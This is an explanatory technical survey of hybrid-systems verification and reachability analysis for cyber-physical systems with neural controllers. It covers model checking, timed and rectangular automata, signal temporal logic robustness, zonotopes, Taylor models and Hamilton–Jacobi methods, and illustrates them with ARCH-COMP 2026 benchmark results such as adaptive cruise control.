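# Statistical model checking and hybrid systems verification for cyber-physical systems with learned components

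## Model checking, physical systems and neural controllers

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car with automatic braking, an aircraft autopilot or a warehouse robot, software senses and acts on a physical process. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a precisely written requirement, such as that a car keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Hybrid systems verification combines the software and physics in one mathematical model and proves statements about every behavior of the model. Statistical model checking (SMC) runs many random simulations to estimate the probability that the requirement holds, with a stated bound on the error. Both methods grew out of model checking, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s to find design errors in concurrent programs and digital hardware.

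Neural networks have made the problem harder. In many current designs, a trained network sets the steering or braking command, or estimates the positions of objects from camera images. Its behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights rather than a rule that someone wrote down, and a change in the input too small for a person to notice can greatly change the output.

### Exhaustive search of a finite model

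Model checking works on a transition system: a set of states, a starting state, and a list of the moves that lead from one state to another. Take a level crossing. The train is far away, near, or on the crossing, and the gate is open or closed, which makes six states. Suppose the design allows these moves:

- far/open → near/open (a train approaches)
- near/open → near/closed (the gate closes)
- near/open → on/open (the train arrives before the gate has closed)
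- near/closed → on/closed (the train arrives)
- on/closed → far/closed (the train leaves)
- far/closed → far/open (the gate opens)

The train must never be on the crossing while the gate is open. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this requirement is G ¬(on ∧ open), where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A model checker starts from far/open and collects every state it can reach. The first round adds near/open. The next adds near/closed and on/open. Because on/open breaks the requirement, the search stops and returns the counterexample, which is the path far/open, near/open, on/open. A counterexample is often the most useful output, because an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong. Adding a signal that holds the train until the gate has closed fixes the problem by removing the third move. A new search then reaches far/open, near/open,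 near/closed, on/closed and far/closed, none of which breaks the requirement. Every further move leads back to one of these five states, so the result covers runs of any length.

Other requirements concern things that should eventually happen. "Every train that comes near eventually crosses" becomes G (near ⇒ F on), where F means "eventually". No finite path can refute this, because the train might still cross later. A counterexample is a loop, such as the system staying in near/open forever because the gate is jammed. In a finite model, a search can find loops too.

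The number of states makes model checking difficult, since thirty yes/no variables already give about a billion. Model checkers either process large sets of states at once as logical formulas or search only up to a fixed number of moves, and both methods still use a finite model.

### Adding physics: the hybrid automaton

The repaired crossing depends on a signal that stops trains. Without one, safety depends on speeds and times, which the six-state model leaves out. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, models a crossing with real-valued quantities. The train travels at up to 50 m/s and is detected 1,000 m from the gate. After some reaction delay, the controller sends the command to lower the gate, which takes 10 s to turn through 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 m. At top speed the train covers the 990 m in 19.8 s,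 so the controller may take at most 9.8 s to react. Delays of 9 s and 11 s give the same finite-state model, but only the 9 s delay is safe.

The state of this model includes real numbers (distance, gate angle, elapsed time), so there are infinitely many states and no search can list them all. The state also changes continuously between switches. Physical processes are also subject to disturbances such as wind gusts, tyre slip and sensor error. A modeller can describe a disturbance by its range alone, which supports only statements about the worst case, or by a probability distribution over that range, which supports statements about probability.

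Henzinger's hybrid automaton is the standard way to combine a system's discrete and continuous parts. It is a finite graph whose nodes are called control modes. Each mode has a flow condition, usually a differential equation for the real-valued variables, and an invariant, which must hold while the system stays in that mode. Each edge has a jump condition that determines when the system may switch and how the switch changes the variables. Initial conditions specify where runs begin.

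His first example is a thermostat with one variable, the temperature x, and two modes, Off and On. In Off, the temperature obeys ẋ = −0.1x, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the invariant is x ≥ 18. In On, it obeys ẋ = 5 − 0.1x, and the invariant is x ≤ 22. The heater may switch on when x < 19 and off when x > 21. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees.

From there the temperature follows x(t) = 20e^(−0.1t), passing 19 after 0.51 time units and reaching 18 after 1.05. The heater may turn on at any time between those two points, and must turn on by the second because the invariant does not allow the temperature to fall below 18. This small automaton therefore represents infinitely many runs with different switching times, all of which keep the temperature between 18 and 22.

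A state of the automaton consists of a mode and a temperature, and a move is either a jump or a period of continuous flow. The automaton is therefore also a transition system, but with infinitely many states, and "can it reach a bad state?" means the same as it did for the crossing. However, no algorithm can answer this question for every hybrid automaton.

### Closing the loop with a neural network

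In control engineering, the physical process is called the plant, and the device that steers it is called the controller. A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps measured or estimated states to control actions. Most networks in this field are feedforward. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

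Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, write the combined system as ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)), where x is the vector of plant states, f contains the equations of motion, and u is the network's output. The plant and controller, each feeding the other, form the closed loop. Verifying the network alone would show only that certain inputs produce certain outputs. Whether the car keeps its distance depends on how those outputs affect the car, which in turn determines the inputs the network receives next.

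A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals of length h, computes an action, and holds that action constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. A hybrid automaton with a single mode can model it if the state also includes a clock that runs at rate 1 and a variable for the current action, which stays constant during flow. The invariant keeps the clock at or below h. When the clock reaches h, a jump resets it to zero and replaces the action with the network's output for the current state.

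Details such as how often the controller takes a reading can change the verdict. One benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues is an inverted pendulum whose angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s after the start. With a reading every 0.05 s, three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement. For the same network and pendulum, immrax, which treats the network as acting continuously, found a run that fails it.

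### Writing the requirement down

Most requirements on closed loops combine two patterns. Under a safety requirement, no run may enter a given set of unsafe states. Under a reach requirement, every run must arrive in a goal set within the time horizon. Together they make a reach-avoid requirement, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) define formally in *Closing the Loop* and which, in their definition, must hold under every admissible disturbance. In a typical case from the 2026 competition, a robot starts in a small square around the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle that spans 1 to 2 in both coordinates, and must be near the origin after 6 s.

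Signal temporal logic (STL) covers these patterns and many more. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for checking simulated signals. Its basic formulas are inequalities μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. G_[0,5] means "at all times in the next 5 s" and F_[0,5] means "at some time in the next 5 s". Operators can be nested to express richer requirements. In a later article, Maler and Ničković describe a stabilisation requirement: whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value of a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL, the required response is F_[0,600] G_[0,300] (|x| < 1).

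An STL requirement can also give a trajectory a number, the robustness value, which measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the requirement. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) traces the modern form of the idea to Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* and Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the rules for calculating the value. An inequality μ(x) ≥ 0 has the value μ(x), "not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over the interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

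Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 10 m for 5 s, that is, G_[0,5] (gap − 10 ≥ 0), and a simulation gives these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14.0 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Gap − 10 (m) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The robustness value is the minimum of the last row, 0.6 m. The trajectory satisfies the requirement, and would still do so if every gap shrank by up to 0.6 m. With a limit of 11 m, the value would be −0.4 m, a violation. If the gap must also return to 12 m at some time between 3 s and 5 s, the margins for that part are −1.4, −1.0 and 0.1 m, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.1 m. Joining the two parts with "and" takes the smaller of their values, 0.6 m and 0.1 m, so the combined robustness value is 0.1 m.

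The calculation used six instants, and the gap might have been smaller between them, so a claim about continuous time also needs a bound on how fast the gap can change. When a requirement combines quantities with different units, such as metres and degrees, the minimum depends on the choice of units and loses its plain physical meaning.

### The running example: adaptive cruise control

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, attached to the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. One category covers neural controllers, and adaptive cruise control is among its oldest problems. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) notes that every edition up to then had used it, and it was again among the 12 benchmarks in 2026.

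Two cars drive in one lane. The one behind, the ego car, has the neural controller and a set speed of 30 m/s. Both cars are driving safely when the one in front, the lead car, suddenly brakes. The plant has six states, with these equations and starting values from Sasaki and colleagues:

| State | Equation | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lead position | ẋ_lead = v_lead | 90 to 110 m |
| Lead speed | v̇_lead = a_lead | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
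| Lead acceleration | ȧ_lead = −2a_lead + 2(−2) − μv_lead² | 0 |
| Ego position | ẋ_ego = v_ego | 10 to 11 m |
| Ego speed | v̇_ego = a_ego | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Ego acceleration | ȧ_ego = −2a_ego + 2u − μv_ego² | 0 |

The −2 in the third row is the lead car's braking command in m/s², and u in the last row is the network's command to the ego car. Because of the factor 2, each car's actual acceleration lags the commanded value but closes most of the gap within a second. The squared-speed term, with constant μ = 0.0001, models air drag and is the only nonlinear term in the plant.

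Every 0.1 s the network receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It has five layers of 20 ReLU units and one output. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) lists the same layer widths, which give 1,821 weights and biases. Although the network is tiny by present standards, each of its 100 ReLU units can be active or at zero, so there are up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations at a single reading, and the run contains 50 readings.

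The requirement compares the distance D_rel = x_lead − x_ego with a safe distance that grows with speed, D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v_ego. For 5 s the first must not fall below the second:

G_[0,5] (D_rel − D_safe ≥ 0)

*OVERT* (2021) also writes the rule as an "always" formula, over 55 discrete time steps. A vehicle can break the rule without crashing, since the safe distance at 30 m/s is 52 m.

In the least favourable start, the lead car is at 90 m and the ego car is at 11 m, moving at 30.2 m/s. The distance is then 79 m and the safe distance 52.28 m, which leaves a margin of 26.72 m. Even an ego car that did not react and held 30.2 m/s would pass from there. Ignoring drag, the lead car would travel 139.5 m in the 5 s and the ego car 151 m. The distance would shrink to 67.5 m, still about 15 m more than the safe distance, and drag on the lead car changes this by only about half a metre. To fail,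 the network would have to speed up markedly behind a braking car. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the benchmark, proving that this network does not do so from any of the permitted starts. The example is useful for showing how methods work, but it is poor evidence that a controller handles emergencies.

### Three questions about a closed loop

The benchmark problem is to determine whether the requirement holds for every starting state and every disturbance. Four of the six starting values range over intervals, so the starting states fill a four-dimensional box, and a proof that the requirement holds must cover every point in it. The cruise control problem has no disturbance, but others do. For example, a unicycle model in the same competition has an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration, which a proof must allow for at every moment.

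**With what probability does the requirement hold, under a stated distribution?** This probability depends on the distribution, which has to be added to the intervals in the table. For instance, all starts in the box might be equally likely, or the lead car's braking might vary at random in some specified way. Suppose a controller failed only in one corner of the box, covering a tenth of each of the four intervals. The answer to the question about every start would be "no", but if all starts were equally likely, the probability of failure would be 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, and a thousand random simulations would probably miss it.

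A proof or estimate applies to the equations, which may not match the physical system. The equations can vary even for one benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous motion with 50 steps of 0.1 s, so their result applies to the step-by-step version. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) show in *NNV* how much such choices can matter. Their cruise control problem was harsher, with a braking command of −5 m/s² and a starting margin of only about 6 m. On a model without drag, with time steps of 0.1 s, their tool proved the controller safe when the lead car started at 27 m/s or more. When they switched to continuous time and added a drag term with μ = 0.0001, the controller failed in every range of starting speeds they tried. They called this surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the model without drag, but the switch to continuous time may also have contributed.

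Results can also hold when the plant model changes. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* kept the cruise controller but replaced the plant with two differential equations learned from data. The reachable distances were similar for all three plant models, and the rule held for each. However, the training data came from simulation, so the comparison used no measurements from a real car.

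## Enclosing all behaviours of a hybrid system

For some simple hybrid automata, an algorithm can sort the infinitely many states into finitely many groups and still give an exact answer. Outside that class, no algorithm always succeeds, so most tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state, and check that it contains no unsafe states. With a neural controller, the tool must also bound the network's output, but the computation for the plant is the same.

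### Timed automata and their regions

The simplest hybrid automata are timed automata, in which every real-valued variable is a clock that rises at rate 1. A jump may reset a clock to zero, and conditions compare it only with fixed numbers. The level crossing fits this form if one clock starts when the controller detects the train and another when it sends the command to lower the gate. The train arrives no earlier than 19.8 s on the first clock, and the gate is shut at 10 s on the second.

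Two clocks have infinitely many pairs of values, but most differences between pairs have no effect on what can happen next. Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata* (1994), first scale all the constants to whole numbers. They then treat two sets of clock values as equivalent under three conditions:

- For each clock, the whole-number parts agree, or both values exceed the largest constant with which the automaton compares that clock.
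- The fractional parts of the clocks come in the same order.
- The same clocks have a fractional part of zero.

The last two conditions ignore any clock that has passed its largest constant. The whole-number parts, together with which fractional parts are zero, determine which jump conditions hold now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. From x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, clock y will reach 1 before x, as it will from every pair with 0 < x < y < 1. All these pairs allow the same jumps in the same order, at slightly different times.

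Alur and Dill call such a group a region. If an automaton compares x with numbers up to 2 and y with numbers up to 1, there are 28 regions, made up of 6 points (such as x = 0, y = 1), 14 open line segments (such as 0 < x = y < 1) and 8 open areas (such as 0 < x < y < 1). Both clocks grow at the same rate, so as time passes the pair moves diagonally through a fixed sequence of regions. From 0 < x < y < 1 it enters the segment where y = 1, then the area where x < 1 < y. The region automaton has one state for each combination of mode and region, and an edge wherever waiting and then jumping leads from one to another. It is finite, so ordinary model checking gives an exact answer.

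The difficulty is the number of regions. For n clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₙ, Alur and Dill prove that there are at most n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2) regions. In the crossing, multiplying all times by 5 turns 19.8 and 10 into the whole numbers 99 and 50, so the limit is 2 · 4 · 200 · 102 = 163,200 regions for each mode. A third clock with a constant of 50 would raise it to about 100 million. Alur and Dill also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A search can follow one path without storing the whole graph, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. However, every known algorithm can take exponential time. Tools such as UPPAAL handle many regions at once by storing limits on the clocks and on the differences between them.

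### Where exact answers stop

Few physical quantities rise at a rate of exactly 1, so a rectangular automaton gives each variable an interval of possible rates in each mode. Every condition compares a single variable with fixed numbers. In the water tank example from *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), the level can fall at any rate between 2 and 4 cm/s with the valve in one position, and rise at any rate between 1 and 3 cm/s with it in the other.

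Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata, in which any jump that changes a variable's interval of rates also gives the variable a new value from a fixed interval, so the old value no longer matters. The proof turns the automaton into a timed one. Two variables replace the water level, one following its lowest possible value and the other its highest. Each has a constant rate in each mode, so it can be rescaled into a clock. An automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, and the region construction then decides reachability.

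Initialization is restrictive because switching a valve does not change how much water is in the tank. If the valve switches when the level is exactly 10 cm, the jump can assign the value 10 without changing the level, so the automaton counts as initialized. If a timer switches the valve, the level could be anything then and has to carry over, which the definition forbids.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that slight generalisations of timed automata make reachability undecidable. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, is enough, as is allowing comparisons between variables when one of them runs at a constant rate other than 1. They showed that such an automaton can imitate any two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test for zero. Given enough time, these machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm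 can decide for every program whether it will halt. The automaton reaches a certain mode exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting.

The main difficulty in the proof is storing a counter of any size in a clock that never exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the automaton has a variable z that can run at rate 2 or rate 1. A counter value of u corresponds to a clock value of 2^(1−u), so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Subtracting one from the count then means doubling the clock. The automaton works in rounds of 4 time units, and a clock that reaches 4 goes back to zero, so it ends each round at the value with which it began. To double a clock c that shows x:

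1. In one round, z runs at rate 2 and resets to zero at the moment when c does. This happens x time units before the end of the round, so z finishes at 2x.
2. In the next round, z runs at rate 1, and both variables reset when z reaches 4. This happens 2x time units before the end, so c finishes at 2x.

Using the two rates in the opposite order halves the clock's value and so adds one to the count. The construction depends on perfect precision. A count of 50 corresponds to a clock value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the automaton must distinguish this value from half of it. No physical clock could do this, which suggests that a method tolerating small errors might avoid the difficulty.

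Tools can also solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists four tools and eleven problems in the 2026 ARCH-COMP category for systems whose variables change at constant rates within each mode.

### Tolerating a small perturbation

Reachability is undecidable for simple classes of hybrid automata even when the number of jumps and the time in each mode are bounded, as Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) point out in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*. They add a tolerance, a positive number δ that the user chooses.

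The method expresses whether a run can reach an unsafe state as a logical formula over the real numbers. The formula is true if there are starting values, durations and end values for each mode that obey the flow, jump and invariant conditions and finish in the unsafe set. Each basic condition has the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0, and weakening the formula means replacing the 0 by −δ. The procedure returns either "safe", which means that no run of the original model reaches an unsafe state within the limits, or "δ-unsafe", which means that some run of the weakened model does.

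A "safe" answer is therefore always correct, but a "δ-unsafe" answer can be a false alarm. For example, the thermostat's temperature never falls below 18 degrees. With a δ of 0.01, weakening the model lets the temperature fall to 17.99 and raises the unsafe limit by 0.01. If temperatures of 17.5 or less are unsafe, the limit rises to 17.51, which the temperature still cannot reach, so "safe" is the only correct answer. If temperatures of 17.995 or less are unsafe, the original model is still safe but the weakened one is not, so the procedure may return either answer.

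Gao and colleagues argue that a design that fails under a tiny perturbation should count as unsafe anyway, because real systems always face some disturbance. This is reasonable when δ is about as large as the real disturbances. However, the same δ applies to every inequality, whether in metres, radians or seconds, so its physical meaning depends on the choice of units.

With the tolerance, the bounded problem is decidable for polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the solutions of most differential equations that occur in practice. *dReach* (Kong, Gao and colleagues) presents the tool that writes the formula. The solver dReal then looks for a solution by dividing the variables' ranges into small boxes and discarding those where the formula cannot hold. The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of variables.

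### Moving a set forward in time

Most reachability tools follow a whole set of states forward instead. The method is simplest for linear dynamics, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are constant matrices and u is a disturbance within known limits. A mass on a spring without friction is a small example. In suitable units its position p and velocity v obey ṗ = v and v̇ = −p, so the point (p, v) moves around a circle at one radian per time unit. The computation goes as follows:

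1. Choose a time step h, here 0.1.
2. Move the set. After a time h, each state x has moved to e^(Ah)x, where e^(Ah) is a fixed matrix. For the spring it is a rotation by 0.1 radian. Applying it to the whole starting set gives the exact set at time h.
3. Cover the times in between. Join the two sets by all the straight lines between their points, then enlarge the result, because the true paths are curved. A point at distance r from the centre follows an arc that rises above the straight line by r(1 − cos(h/2)), or 0.125% of r. Halving the step reduces this to about a quarter.
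4. Add the disturbance. A push of at most 0.01 in acceleration can shift the state by at most 0.001 in one step. Add every possible shift to every point of the set.
5. Repeat from the set at time h.

If Rₖ is the set after k steps and V is the set of possible shifts, the procedure is Rₖ₊₁ = e^(Ah)Rₖ ⊕ V, where ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. The shifts add up to at most 0.063 over one full oscillation of the spring. The enlargement in step 3 does not accumulate, because the next step starts from the set at time h.

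Covering the times between steps can still take up most of the computing time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a beam fixed at one end and pulled at the other, modelled with up to 2,000 variables. The speed at one point must stay below a limit while the force lies between 9,900 and 10,100. JuliaReach, an open-source tool, took 3.7 s on the largest version when the force was an unknown constant. When the force could vary freely over time, the tool needed time steps of 10⁻⁹ and took 869 s. Checking the varying force only at instants about 10⁻⁶ apart took 6.5 s, but that result does not cover the times between those instants.

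### Zonotopes and the wrapping effect

The procedure needs a type of set that a computer can store, move and add with little computation. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes are easy to store, but a rotated box no longer has sides parallel to the axes, and enclosing it in a new box that does makes the set larger.

Suppose the spring starts anywhere in the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, with no disturbance, and each step is a rotation by 45°. The corners of the rotated square lie on the axes, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, so the new box extends from −1.41 to 1.41. The next step multiplies the width by √2 again. After eight steps, a full turn, the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as at the start, although every state is back where it began. This growth, called the wrapping effect, is worse with smaller steps. A rotation by 0.1 radian widens the box by only 9.5%, but a full turn takes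 63 such steps and makes the box about 300 times as wide.

Zonotopes avoid this. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₘ, its generators, and contains all the points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The starting square has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A matrix M maps each point c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ of a zonotope to Mc + α₁Mg₁ + … + αₘMgₘ, so the image is exactly the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mg₁ to Mgₘ. Eight rotations by 45° return both generators to their starting values, so the computed set is the original square. Adding two zonotopes is also exact. The centre of the result is the sum of the two centres, and its generators are those of both zonotopes. Zonotopes are also compact in high dimensions. For example, a box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners but only 100 generators.

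Each disturbance adds generators, so the list grows at every step. Tools limit the number of generators per dimension, called the zonotope order, and replace the surplus with an enclosing box, which brings back some wrapping. One benchmark of Althoff and colleagues is a platoon of three vehicles that can lose contact with each other at any time. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved a spacing limit of 50 m with order 400 and a time step of 0.02 s. Proving the tighter limit of 42 m took order 800 and a step of 0.009 s, and the computing time rose from 8 to 25 s.

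A set can also be stored as a support function, which lists how far the set extends in chosen directions. This suits a large model with a requirement on a single quantity, because the tool needs only the directions relevant to that quantity. SpaceEx, which Ábrahám's *Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis* dates to 2011, brought this approach into wide use. Only CORA and JuliaReach entered the linear category in 2026.

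The largest models in that category describe heat spreading through a block, with one variable for the temperature at each point of a mesh. The tools have to bound the highest temperature at the centre. On a mesh of 50 × 50 × 50 points (125,000 variables), CORA took 20 minutes, while JuliaReach took 53 minutes and covered only discrete instants, not the time between them. Neither solved the version with a million variables, for which a full matrix would fill eight terabytes. The highest temperature also depends on the mesh size. It is 0.0297 in the 1,000-variable model and 0.0101 in the million-variable one, so a bound proved correctly for the coarse mesh can be wrong for the block by a factor of about three.

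Developers know most of these benchmarks in advance and tune their tools for each one. To measure performance without tuning, the organisers also generate random problems on the evaluation server and place the unsafe sets at the edge of a computed reachable set. CORA solved all six random problems, including one with 5,000 variables, which took 27 s. JuliaReach solved those with 10 and 50 variables but none with 500 or more.

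### Nonlinear dynamics and Taylor models

With nonlinear equations, no single matrix moves every state. One solution is to replace the equations with linear ones near the current set and treat the difference as a disturbance. In the cruise control problem, the drag term is 0.0001v². Expanded around 30 m/s, it equals 0.0001 × (900 + 60(v − 30) + (v − 30)²), where only the last square is nonlinear. While the speed stays within 5 m/s of 30, that square contributes at most 0.0025. The tool adds a disturbance of that size and continues as before. This works well for small sets and weak nonlinearity, but the error grows with the square of the set's width.

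Taylor models follow the curvature more closely. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that bounds the error. Flow*, which Ábrahám dates to 2013, is built on them, and JuliaReach uses them for its nonlinear problems.

For example, an object slowing through drag alone obeys v̇ = −v² in suitable units. If its starting speed s is between 0.9 and 1.1, its speed at time t is s − s²t to first order. The tool guesses an interval for the error in this polynomial, say from −0.001 to 0.014 for all times up to 0.1. It checks the guess using the integral form of the equation, in which the speed at time t is s minus the integral of v² from 0 to t. Substituting the polynomial plus any error in the guessed interval for v in the integral gives a new error between −0.0003 and 0.0131. Because this range lies inside the guessed interval, a standard fixed-point theorem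 shows that the true solution's error does too. If the check fails, the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step.

At time 0.1 the Taylor model bounds the speed between 0.818 and 0.993, while the true range is 0.826 to 0.991. Plain interval arithmetic on the same polynomial gives a much wider range, 0.779 to 1.019, even before allowing for the error, because it treats s and s² as unrelated and combines the lowest s with the highest s². This range is wider than the one at the start, although the true range has narrowed. The polynomial also records how the present speed depends on the starting speed, so the next step can use that relationship again.

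*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on seven problems. Four of the tools compute reachable sets, while KeYmaera X uses deductive proof and PRoTECT uses barrier certificates. A model of enzyme activity with seven variables shows how much the size of the starting set matters. Each variable starts within a given distance of a central value, and the table gives the width of the fourth variable's computed range after 20 time units.

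| Tool | Width, start ±0.01 | Width, start ±0.05 | Width, start ±0.1 | Time for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 299 s |
| CORA | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 248 s |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 1,820 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.9 s |

When the starting range was made ten times as wide, JuliaReach's final set became about ten times as wide and DynIbex's about 200 times as wide, even though DynIbex had divided the widest starting set into 64 pieces. Dividing the starting set is the usual remedy when the computed set grows too fast, but halving each of seven ranges already gives 128 pieces. On a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA's developers divided the starting set into 13 pieces and inserted two artificial switching surfaces to keep the computed set from growing out of control. JuliaReach verified the same problem in 0.4 s.

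These results do not show that one tool is best. Only CORA handled a model of an electrical grid after a fault, which has 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations. JuliaReach has no method for systems that combine these two kinds of equations.

### Crossing a switching condition

When a set reaches a jump condition, the tool cuts out the part that meets the condition, applies the jump and continues with the equations of the new mode. A slice of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a new zonotope and loses some precision. The tool also has to handle several successive sets that meet the condition, because different parts of the set reach it at different times.

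In the thermostat example, the heater may switch on at any time between 0.51 and 1.05. With a time step of 0.05, about 11 successive sets meet the switching condition, and each could start a separate branch that splits again at later switches. Merging them into one set of temperatures from 18 to 19 degrees avoids this branching. Merging loses no precision here because temperature is the only variable. With several variables, the merged set usually contains combinations of values that no run produces.

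In one linear benchmark from Althoff and colleagues, a spacecraft approaches a target and may have to abort. When the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, CORA needed 11 s and JuliaReach 1.2 s. When it could come at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA needed 239 s and JuliaReach produced no result. On the nonlinear version, Geretti and colleagues report that Ariadne failed because it had no way to merge the many branches.

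Switches at fixed times are much easier to handle, because all states jump together and the set of states does not have to be cut at a switching boundary. A brake model in the linear category has a controller that reads the state every 0.0001 s, which produces 1,001 jumps. JuliaReach verified the version with exact timing in 0.1 s, and CORA took 23 s. A sample-and-hold neural controller also switches at fixed times.

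Grazing contact is harder to enclose. In a predator–prey model, the cycle passes very close to the edge of a circular switching region, so trajectories from some starting states cross the edge twice and others cross it four times. A tool has to track both cases and still end with a small set. All four reachability tools did this in 1.6 to 81 s, but the starting range was only ±0.012 in one variable.

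### Working backwards with Hamilton–Jacobi equations

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe set and finds every state from which a run could be forced into it. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, negative inside it. The method computes a function V(x, t), the smallest value of g during the next t time units if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. V starts out equal to g and then obeys

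∂V/∂t = min(0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)),

where u is the control action, d is the disturbance, f contains the equations of motion, and ∇V is the vector of slopes of V. The margin can only shrink as the time horizon grows, and it shrinks at the rate that the worst disturbance can force against the best control. Where V is negative, no controller can guarantee safety.

For example, a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. If a stationary obstacle is ahead, V is negative wherever the gap to it is shorter than this distance, so a car travelling at 10 m/s cannot avoid a collision when the gap is less than 10 m. The boundary of the set where V is negative is a curve, which the method finds without assuming any particular shape. A single result covers every starting state.

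The usual way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the grid for the braking car has 10,000 values. The cruise control problem has five variables once the gap replaces the two positions, so its grid has 10¹⁰ values and takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. A sixth variable would raise this to eight terabytes. Standard grid solvers also compute V only approximately, so their result is not a guaranteed enclosure without a separate bound on the error.

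### What "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" mean

An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe but cannot prove that it is unsafe. If the computed set does not overlap the unsafe set, no run reaches an unsafe state, and the requirement is verified. If the two sets overlap, the overlap might contain only states that no run reaches, so the result is unknown. Falsifying the requirement takes a run that violates it, or a set that contains only reachable states and overlaps the unsafe set. A reach requirement is verified only if the whole computed set lies inside the goal.

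The spring example can produce all three results. If positions of 3 or more are unsafe, boxes with 45° steps give an unknown result because they extend to 4 after half a turn. Zonotopes verify the requirement because they never extend past 1.41. If positions of 1.4 or more are unsafe instead, the run that starts at (1, 1) falsifies the requirement by reaching 1.41 after an eighth of a turn.

After an unknown result, a tool can try again with greater precision. On the random linear problems, JuliaReach started with a time step of 0.01, halved it after each inconclusive attempt and gave up below 0.00001, which allows ten attempts. Repeated failure may mean the system is unsafe or only that the method is too coarse. In the spacecraft benchmark, a counterexample showed that the spacecraft could exceed the original speed limit of 0.05 m/s during the final approach, and the organisers raised the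 limit to 0.055 m/s.

Set computation normally verifies a requirement only up to a time limit. The result extends to unlimited time if the set eventually returns inside an earlier one, because the sets already computed then contain all later behaviour. CORA did this for a platoon whose vehicles lose contact at uncertain times, by enlarging the set at 50 s by 1% and checking that later sets returned inside it.

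Two tools can also both report "verified" after solving different problems. In a traffic benchmark from the nonlinear category, a car follows a planned path while unknown disturbances affect its steering and acceleration. JuliaReach verified it in 32 s, CORA in 152 s and DynIbex in 573 s. The benchmark allows the disturbances to change at any moment, but Geretti and colleagues note that JuliaReach does not support this and treated each disturbance as an unknown constant. Its proof therefore does not cover, for example, a push on the steering that keeps changing direction.

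## Reachable sets with a neural network in the loop

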